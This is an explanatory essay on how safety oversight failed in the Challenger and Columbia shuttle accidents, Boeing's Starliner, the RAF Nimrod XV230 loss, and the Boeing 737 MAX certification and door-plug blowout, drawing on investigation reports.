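In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch until then, and gas got past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it still had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

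Even before those tests, Thiokol had told Marshall that cold made a leak more likely. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, took this point to the next review within the centre in an 18-page briefing. By the final review at NASA headquarters, the briefing had shrunk to one chart that did not mention temperature.

In July 1985, after the severe nozzle damage, Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal bar on flying until somebody resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Marshall did not tell the shuttle programme's managers in Houston about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known of it either, although company letters cited the record that contained it.

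That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to help clear old problems off the tracking list. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who was still working on a fix for the rings, wrote a memo recommending that the O-ring entries be closed. When the commission's chairman asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake. Because the problem was marked closed, nobody received the usual reminder to discuss it at the readiness review.

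Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters once on the history of ring damage, in August 1985, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged that the briefing contained enough detail to require a fix before the next flight. Senior officials had therefore heard about the rings, though they do not seem to have heard about the cold.

The engineers only partly understood the hazard. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, wrote in July 1985 that a field joint could fail and kill people, but neither organisation compared all the flights by temperature. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found field-joint damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer and on all four at 63 degrees or colder.

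All four cold flights came after the rise in test pressure, so the higher pressure might have explained their damage. But of the 15 flights after that rise, only six had damaged field joints. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among those six is about one in 90. The cut-off temperature was chosen in hindsight, so these odds somewhat overstate the evidence, but either organisation could have made the comparison in an afternoon with records that both already had.

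### The night before the launch

NASA managed the shuttle through four levels. Contractors were at Level IV, project managers such as Mulloy at Level III, the programme manager Arnold Aldrich in Houston at Level II, and headquarters at Level I. The top two levels and the launch director had the power to stop a launch.

On January 27, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature might fall to 18 degrees overnight, and they raised the alarm within hours. In a first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay, and he advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to warn Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. He testified to the Rogers Commission that he himself decided not to take the matter up to Level II.

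At a second conference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Mulloy disputed the evidence. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and muted the line for half an hour.

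Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. He later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would fail. Thiokol could not prove this, because nobody can be certain that a seal will leak.

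When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's managers had not heard the argument in Utah and took the recommendation as Thiokol's considered view, though their own reaction had helped produce it. Hardy had said he would respect a refusal from Thiokol, but Thiokol's managers dropped theirs after hearing what he and Mulloy thought of it. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's comments had made much difference to him.

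Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, still argued for a delay after the conference ended. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 p.m. to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring concern was a Level III matter and that his level had resolved it. Launch director Gene Thomas, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, the head of shuttle flights at headquarters and Aldrich all said they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The joint was at about 31 degrees at launch, and Thomas said he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known.

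### The silent safety programme

NASA had a separate safety staff whose job was to catch this kind of breakdown. In a part of its report titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission noted that no witness had mentioned these staff in hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference, and the team that managed the countdown did not include one.

NASA's safety staff was small and lacked independence. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had 20 people. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. Many safety offices at Kennedy reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

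Until 1983, Marshall had to report nearly all its problems to Houston. That year NASA narrowed the requirement to problems with parts that several projects shared or that connected one project's equipment to another's. Houston's own safety director had proposed the change, and later said it was meant to streamline the system. Marshall kept writing monthly lists of problems, but during 1984 and 1985 it sent none to Aldrich's office. The only copy sent to the Houston centre went to a flight-control engineer.

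Wiley Bunn, who ran the quality office at Marshall, told the commission that the trend in ring damage "just jumps off the page at you" once somebody puts the data together, which nobody had done. His office collected reports, but nobody treated analysing them as urgent, and the office was losing staff while the number of flights rose.

Congress had created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, for the same purpose after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel had a broad brief and looked at the shuttle's brakes, tyres and spare parts, among many other things, but it never examined the booster joint or the joint's problems in flight. A second group, the Crew Safety Panel, had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA disbanded it around the time of the first shuttle flights because the agency expected to need such a panel only during development.

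### Did managers drift or choose?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why these overseers were weak in a 1990 article, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*. Because the safety bodies were separate from NASA's engineering work, they relied on the engineers to tell them what was happening. They also needed NASA's staff, money and cooperation, while NASA benefited from their approval, so both sides had reason to bargain quietly and avoid confrontation. An overseer that moved closer to the work would see more of it but would depend more on the people it was checking.

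The commission's account of the advisory panel fits her argument well. By law the panel reviewed the studies and plans "referred to it", up to four of its nine members could come from NASA, and all its staff were NASA employees. The Marshall quality office fits only partly. It was close enough to see the data but still missed the trend, apparently as much because of staffing as because of dependence.

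Vaughan's later book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), focuses on the engineers and managers. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises its two main ideas. *Normalization of deviance* is the gradual process by which people come to treat an anomaly as normal. Each time a shuttle returned safely with a burned O-ring, engineers added the damage to the experience they used to judge the next flight. *Structural secrecy* means that information doesn't reach the people who need it because of the organisation's layers, even though nobody decided to hide it.

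Others have blamed the managers more directly. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation, and that managers overruled the engineers because they could. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, says the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew of the hazard or should have known. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette, in which each lucky escape makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer. His comparison is consistent with both Vaughan's explanation and the view that the managers were to blame.

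The main question is whether the managers thought they were following the rules. In favour of Vaughan's reading, both organisations had called the damage "acceptable" in writing for years and had presented its history to headquarters, which people who are hiding something seldom do. But slow drift does not explain why Reinartz set aside Lovingood's advice to call Aldrich, or why Mason asked an engineer to stop thinking like an engineer. Those individual decisions explain why the rings flew that morning, though drift probably explains why they were still in use in 1986. An outside reviewer with a fixed standard might have helped with the drift, but on the last night it would have helped more if Boisjoly had been able to telephone the launch director.

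### Columbia: evidence that nobody collected

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas got in through the hole and destroyed the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave as much weight to NASA's organisation as to the foam. Vaughan wrote most of its chapter comparing the Columbia and Challenger accidents.

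By then NASA had handed much of the daily work to a contractor. In 1996 it signed an operations contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace companies, which prepared the shuttles and helped to fly them. NASA kept the final decision on each launch. Its managers described their new role as a move from "oversight" to "insight", meaning that government staff would spend less time watching the work and more time reviewing the data the contractor reported.

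NASA made the change partly because of money. The shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40 percent in the 1990s, Warwick reported in Flight International when the board published its findings. Board member John Logsdon said that NASA also came to believe the shuttle was a mature machine, which led it to hand over operations and step back from checking safety, and he called that a mistake.

NASA also sharply cut the number of points in the work at which a government inspector had to examine the hardware in person. Stephen Turcotte, another board member, said that aircraft inspectors change what they look at as the aircraft age, and that the shuttle programme had not done so. More inspectors in the hangar would not have seen foam strike a wing during launch, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board placed its discussion of quality inspections among matters not directly related to the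 loss of the shuttle.

The bolt catchers show more clearly what NASA lost by checking less. They had to trap pieces of the explosive bolts when the boosters separated from the fuel tank, and they belonged to the same highest category of critical parts as the O-rings. According to the list of findings that Spaceflight Now published, engineers had certified the catchers by extrapolating from tests of similar ones and had never tested the flight hardware. When the board had a few tested, they fell short of the required safety margin of 1.4. The board also found the quality checks too weak to show whether the contractor had met its contract or whether the part would work.

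The day after the launch, engineers reviewing film saw the foam hit the wing, but the film did not show how much damage it had done. In the following days, according to the board's account reproduced by Spaceflight Now, employees of United Space Alliance and Boeing exchanged emails about the strike, and staff entered it in the Mission Control log. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a formula tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller. The US military had telescopes and satellites that could probably have photographed the wing in orbit.

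A joint team assessed the strike, led by Rodney Rocha of NASA and a counterpart from United Space Alliance. Engineers asked for pictures three times by different routes. One request came through a manager at United Space Alliance, so the contractor was also trying to get images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the effort to get them from the military after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for them. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), a news account of the findings, describes eight missed opportunities and an email from Rocha that went unanswered. He also wrote a sharper email that he did not send.

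Managers would not ask for a picture without evidence of serious damage, which the engineers could not get without the picture. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, much as Lund had tried to do 17 years earlier. The assessment team also had no clear place in the chain of command, so its requests reached managers as informal enquiries that nobody seemed responsible for. The board judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had discovered the damage within about a week, though a photograph would not have guaranteed the crew's survival.

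### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take some decisions away from the people responsible for the schedule. Turcotte told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

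Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, judged whether each flight met it and waived it, all while running a project with a stake in flying. Under the board's plan, he could have argued for a waiver, but the new body would have granted or refused it. The plan's effect on Columbia is less certain because the dispute over images did not involve a waiver. Still, engineers with their own standing and budget might have insisted on getting the images.

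NASA set up the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. Soon afterwards a new administrator moved much of the responsibility to senior engineers at the agency's centres. Under the arrangement that lasted, a project's chief engineer has a line of authority separate from the project manager's and can take a disagreement up that line, as far as the head of the agency. This protects an engineer who objects, but the board had asked for more. Project managers still run the work, and an engineer can appeal only if they know about a problem.

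Seven members of the group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again doubted how deep the reforms went. In *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues warned that approving NASA's response to each recommendation one at a time could make it seem that NASA had accomplished more than it had. NASA could create the right office while managers kept asking engineers to prove that a vehicle was dangerous.

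### Starliner: who owned the problem?

By the 2010s NASA was giving contractors more responsibility than it had under "insight". It paid Boeing and SpaceX fixed prices to develop spacecraft that the companies would own and operate, while NASA set the safety requirements and certified the results. Boeing bought Starliner's thrusters from another company, so evidence about their limits had to pass from the supplier to Boeing and then to NASA, which would put astronauts on board.

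The arrangement had already failed once, in 2019, when an uncrewed Starliner did not reach the space station because its software had set a clock wrongly. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said the following year that his staff had perhaps paid more attention to SpaceX because its methods were newer, and not enough to Boeing's more familiar ones. As in the experiments on shared checking, people were less vigilant when they trusted their partner.

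Starliner launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on June 5, 2024, for a mission of 8 to 14 days. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and helium leaked from the system that drives them. Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that the flight lasted 93 days. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring its crew home safely. NASA's managers were not convinced, so they had it return empty, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

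NASA published its 311-page investigation report on February 19, 2026. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reports that the investigators raised concerns about the programme's leadership as well as the hardware failures. Military Aerospace reports that they also found gaps in *qualification*, the testing that shows a part can survive real flight conditions. Reviewing a thruster's records cannot make up for a missing test. The Columbia board had found the same weakness in the bolt catchers.

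Boeing was responsible for delivering working thrusters for Starliner, since it had designed the capsule and chosen the supplier. But when NASA announced the findings, it acknowledged that it had accepted the capsule Boeing built. This made NASA answerable for flying people in it, whatever the contract said about who should pay for repairs. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

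NASA took about 20 months after the launch to put that judgment on record. When its administrator, Jared Isaacman, released the report, he classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the category that also covers Challenger and Columbia. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which never looked at the booster joint, would also brief Congress, according to his letter to staff, quoted in NASASpaceflight (2026).

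### The same habits, different gaps

In both shuttle accidents, managers expected the people who were worried to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They may not have noticed doing this, because a vehicle that has flown many times seems safe until somebody shows otherwise. In 2024, when NASA was deciding how to bring the Starliner crew home, its managers instead asked whether Boeing could show that the thrusters were safe. They were not satisfied, so they decided against bringing the crew home on Starliner. They had a second spacecraft available, which made refusing much easier than it would have been for Mulloy in 1986.

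Oversight failed at a different task in each shuttle accident. Before Challenger, engineers had collected most of the evidence and recognised that the joint was dangerous, although they had not worked out how strongly the danger depended on temperature. Their warning was then mishandled, both in reporting and in the decision to launch. One telephone call to Thomas would probably have stopped the launch. On Columbia, even if Rocha had reached every senior official in NASA, he would have had no picture of the wing to show them, because he lacked the authority to order one.

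## What goes wrong when an overseer relies on the developer's own safety work?

Marshall's engineers could argue with Thiokol about the booster joint because they had studied the test results themselves. Other overseers work further from the evidence. Some decide whether to accept the developer's finished analysis, while others let the developer's employees do the checking on the overseer's behalf. Both arrangements save a lot of work, but both have failed in aviation accidents that killed 360 people.

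The finished analysis is often a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted one for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft after an independent adviser had approved the work without reading it. Under *delegation*, a regulator lets the developer's staff make checks on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on delegation when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

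### The fire aboard Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another bay. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic extinguisher and that nobody could reach in flight. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the government's two-year review of the accident and later recounted these events in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

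The fire probably started where fuel met a very hot air pipe in a bay beside one of the tanks. Hawker Siddeley, the Nimrod's original manufacturer, fitted the pipe in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, from which fuel could overflow into the same area, in about 1989. Haddon-Cave's summary of his findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, treats all three changes as crucial to the accident. Nimrods had therefore flown with the complete hazard for about 17 years before the accident.

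The ministry had a chance to find it. Rules introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, including old ones. BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod from British Aerospace, wrote the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team was the customer, and in the third phase it had to resolve any remaining risks. QinetiQ, once part of the ministry, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

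BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards carried both labels, so at least 40 percent but less than 70 percent were unfinished. Many of the open entries had only a vague note that they needed further work. One of them was Hazard H73, the danger of a fire from the hot-air pipe. BAE's engineers had recorded this hazard, which probably destroyed XV230 two years later, but had not properly assessed it.

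A person could have seen that the work was unfinished without understanding aircraft. Forty percent of the entries were open, so someone who picked five at random would have had about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one open entry (1 − 0.6⁵). With ten entries, the chance would have been above 99 percent.

### Why did nobody read the reports?

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative who asked no searching questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

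The project team had a fairly junior person manage the safety case with little supervision, and its staff did not read the reports carefully. They never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. The ministry may have believed it had bought an audit, while QinetiQ may have believed it was there only to give advice when asked.

Each party could point to another's work. BAE Systems had marked its open entries for further work, which it could regard as the customer's job once the customer accepted the reports. The project team had an analysis from the aircraft's manufacturer and a signature from an independent adviser. The manufacturer had told QinetiQ that the work was complete, and QinetiQ's client seemed satisfied. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave said people had assumed they could relax after outsourcing the safety case to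 the Nimrod's original manufacturers.

The three organisations also all believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This shared belief made the failure a common-cause one, and it probably did more harm than their trust in one another. People who expect to find nothing will treat a safety case as paperwork, and extra readers with the same expectation don't help much.

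BAE's concealment complicates the comparison with the laboratory pairs who slacked because they had a partner, since the customer was misled and not simply lazy. But BAE could pass off the work as complete at a meeting only because nobody on the customer's side had read it.

The project team then had to deal with the remaining risks itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". By the end of 2004 the team had evidence beyond BAE's paperwork, because a hot-air duct had burst that November on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said the burst should have been a "wake up call".

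### Who was checking the customer?

Six years before the handover meetings, a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and was losing experience. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Nimrod Review's chapter on the ministry's failings, the warnings were dismissed in the notes of a meeting about the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

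The ministry then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20 percent over five years. During the reorganisations that followed, it abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety also ceased to exist. The ministry removed a level of senior officers above the project team's leader, who told the review he had at times felt "abandoned".

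The Nimrod Review accepts that these pressures explain some of the team's failures without excusing them. The pressures also cast doubt on Haddon-Cave's boldest claim, that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. A careful reader would almost certainly have noticed that H73 was open, but somebody would then have had to pay to change the pipework or else stop using part of it. The aircraft was old, and the ministry had once planned to retire it in 2006 but was keeping it in service because its replacement was late. The team might have found the money for a hazard this serious, but it was under orders to save.

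### The companies' replies and the reforms

BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it needed time to study the report and would seek to learn from it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

BAE was right that some doubt remained. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, and investigators could only rank the possible sources of the fuel. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot-air ducting ignited it, and British and American accident specialists had confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's earlier inquiry. BAE's statement did not address the criticism that its safety case should have dealt with a very hot pipe near fuel, however the fuel got there. Haddon-Cave called BAE "a company in denial" throughout his review, according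 to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

The review itself depended on the Ministry of Defence, one of the organisations it was judging. It had no statutory powers, met on ministry premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Pennington still thought the review's conclusions left no doubt about its independence, and it criticised two former heads of defence logistics by name.

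Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament how he would carry them out, including by creating a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Haddon-Cave wanted this regulator to be independent of the people who flew and supported the aircraft, so that a cost target in one part of the ministry could not quietly weaken the checks on another.

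Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to write its own safety cases, keep them short and call them "risk cases". The new name was meant to stop people from assuming from the start that an aircraft was safe. Writing safety cases in-house forces the customer to think through the hazards, although it still needs the designer's drawings and knowledge to do that well. Haddon-Cave accepted some outsourcing, provided the ministry remained an "intelligent customer" with enough expertise of its own to question what it received. That expertise requires engineers, whom the ministry had been losing for years.

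### How delegation works

The FAA's problem with the 737 MAX was different, because much of the checking took place inside Boeing. American law lets the agency delegate the examinations, tests and inspections required for a certificate to qualified private people. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the process used for the MAX. It is a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

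Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in June 2012, and the FAA had to decide which rules the aircraft must meet. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing airliner, some of the applicable rules dated from 1967, when the original 737 was approved. Boeing did not have to reassess any part that its changes left unaffected. The panel found that this approach worked for individual changes but gave too little attention to how multiple changes interacted.

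The FAA then chose which approvals to keep and which to delegate to a unit within Boeing. The company's designers ran tests and analyses to show that the aircraft met each rule. A *unit member*, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA, decided whether the evidence was good enough for each delegated item, and FAA engineers decided for the rest. The FAA office that made many of the FAA's decisions also supervised the Boeing unit, so both jobs suffered when the office was short of staff.

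The FAA issued the certificate in March 2017, after delegating a high percentage of the approvals. The panel held that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved, but found that the FAA had not stayed closely involved with a flight-control program called MCAS.

### How MCAS changed during certification

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which were larger and further forward than the old ones, tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres.

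Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It acted only when a sensor showed the nose at a steep angle to the airflow and the aircraft was under strong g-forces. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

In 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also pitched up too easily at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to correct this. Tail surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. They also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft does not produce strong g-forces. After that, a false reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS, which could act again after the pilots had countered it.

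Each change had a sensible engineering reason. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing the consequences.

Boeing did not consistently revise the safety assessments after the redesign, and nobody adequately checked the assumptions behind them or examined how a fault might affect the pilots' workload. The company's hazard assessment assumed that pilots who felt heavy control forces would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve them. The documents Boeing submitted also never presented MCAS as one complete function, so a reviewer would have had to piece together how it worked from information scattered across them.

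On October 29, 2018, false readings from one sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly after it took off from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. According to the panel, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and the certification process may not have accounted for how much the crews would have to handle at once.

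### What did the FAA's engineers know?

The FAA's flight-test staff had learned of the more powerful MCAS, but key certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to the inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

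The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed also misunderstood MCAS. It still believed that the software worked only in high-speed turns when it agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about this. Without an entry in the manual, pilots flying the plane had little chance of knowing that the software existed.

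The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, and the committee's staff found that Boeing had not told the FAA. The staff also found several cases in which unit members knew of a safety concern and did not pass it on. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the staff called this "conflicted representation" and listed it among the main factors behind the accidents.

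The FAA set up the technical panel, which worked for about five months but spent only two weeks on an intensive review of Boeing's documents. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report. The panel mostly described poor communication. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee accused Boeing's managers of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing's later admission supports the committee's harsher reading, at least for pilot training. Both inquiries found that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to judge it independently.

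Even if the FAA had delegated nothing, its engineers would have received the same outdated assessments and might well have approved them. To catch the problem, they would have needed to know that the software had changed, and the people who knew this best worked at Boeing. Some of the FAA's engineers also had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft, and the agency had very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines.

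Unit members should have been able to fill that gap, since they could learn about a redesign from their colleagues. But the technical panel heard reports of undue pressure on unit members, and it recommended that they be free to talk to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation". Hart's letter adds that the delegation system may have become so bureaucratic that it stifled necessary conversations.

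### Comparing the adviser with the delegated checker

QinetiQ and Boeing's unit members had nearly opposite weaknesses. BAE Systems did not employ QinetiQ's staff, so it could not cut their pay if they refused to sign, but they failed because they did not know what was in the reports. The customer can fairly easily address this by asking the adviser which documents it read, which entries it tested and what it found wrong. If the adviser found nothing wrong, either the work was unusually good or the adviser did little checking.

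The unit members were close to the work and could see a great deal of it, but the company they were checking also employed them. More reading would not have solved that problem. They needed protection from their managers and a direct line to someone at the FAA. Vaughan described the same trade-off between closeness and independence at NASA.

An overseer also has a harder time catching a bad delegated approval than a flawed safety case it hasn't read yet. The Nimrod project team had BAE's reports, and anyone on the team could have opened them and found the gaps. A regulator that delegates an approval may receive little more than the decision. To find a mistake, it has to pick that decision out of a very large number and ask for the evidence behind it.

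Delegation can help catch hazards earlier, because unit members work alongside the designers for years and can object before a change is built. An outside adviser who arrives at the handover meeting sees the design as it stands that day, or as the developer describes it. MCAS changed about a year before certification, so a unit member who felt free to call the FAA would have been better placed to stop the change than any outside adviser reading the final documents.

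### Why regulators still delegate

Most aviation authorities delegate, partly because they cannot hire enough people who understand every system in a modern aircraft. Two weeks after the FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. That is $180,000 per employee, so the $1.8 billion looks like an annual figure.

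Elwell was defending his agency's system when he gave the estimate, which covers only the most extreme alternative. The FAA could reserve approval of a few new and dangerous features for itself at far lower cost, if its engineers could tell which features those were. Money alone would not solve the problem, because many of the people most qualified for those 10,000 posts already work for manufacturers, and new recruits would take years to learn what a Boeing specialist knows.

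The safety record also supports delegation, but only weakly. In his 2019 letter, Hart credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, and nobody has run a comparable system without delegation to measure the difference.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new unit member individually. It prohibits the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with unit members' work and requires the FAA to assign its own specialists to advise the members and stay in contact with them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command,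 a description that closely fits MCAS.

These rules address the problems the investigators found, but two reports from the same winter gave reason for doubt. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the effort to return the MAX to service, when the FAA had good reason to be on guard. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, but the office doubted that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still short of engineers.

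The 2020 law also created an expert panel, which found in a February 2024 report that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in ways that made it harder for managers to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through members' salaries and their place in the order of layoffs. Probably no law could remove this risk completely while unit members remain Boeing employees.

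### The door plug

Another 737 MAX had failed by the time the panel reported. On January 5, 2024, a *door plug*, which fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit, blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines aircraft minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. None of the 177 people aboard died. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could repair faulty rivets beside it. Boeing required a record whenever somebody removed such a part, and that record would have triggered an inspection after the part went back. Nobody made the record, so no inspector knew to check the plug. It went back without its bolts, and the cabin wall soon hid the error.

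In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the procedure consistently. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor, because the agency had not adequately identified repeated failures in the procedure or made sure that Boeing corrected them.

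The FAA had already taken back one delegated power. Since late 2019, its own inspectors, rather than Boeing's unit, had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, including the Alaska Airlines aircraft. This did not help, because an inspector examining a finished aircraft could not see behind the cabin wall, and the paperwork did not show that anybody had opened the plug. Anyone who read the Nimrod's reports would have seen the gaps, but even a diligent reader of the door plug paperwork would have found nothing. To catch the problem, an inspector would have had to be on the factory floor or compare the records with the work under way.

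FAA head Mike Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that his agency had been too hands-off before the accident and had relied too much on paperwork audits. It had since placed more inspectors in the factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month.

In May 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to run its delegated unit. That September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The agency said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. The door plug case supports that reasoning, since an inspector could have seen the missing bolts during the repair but not at the final check.

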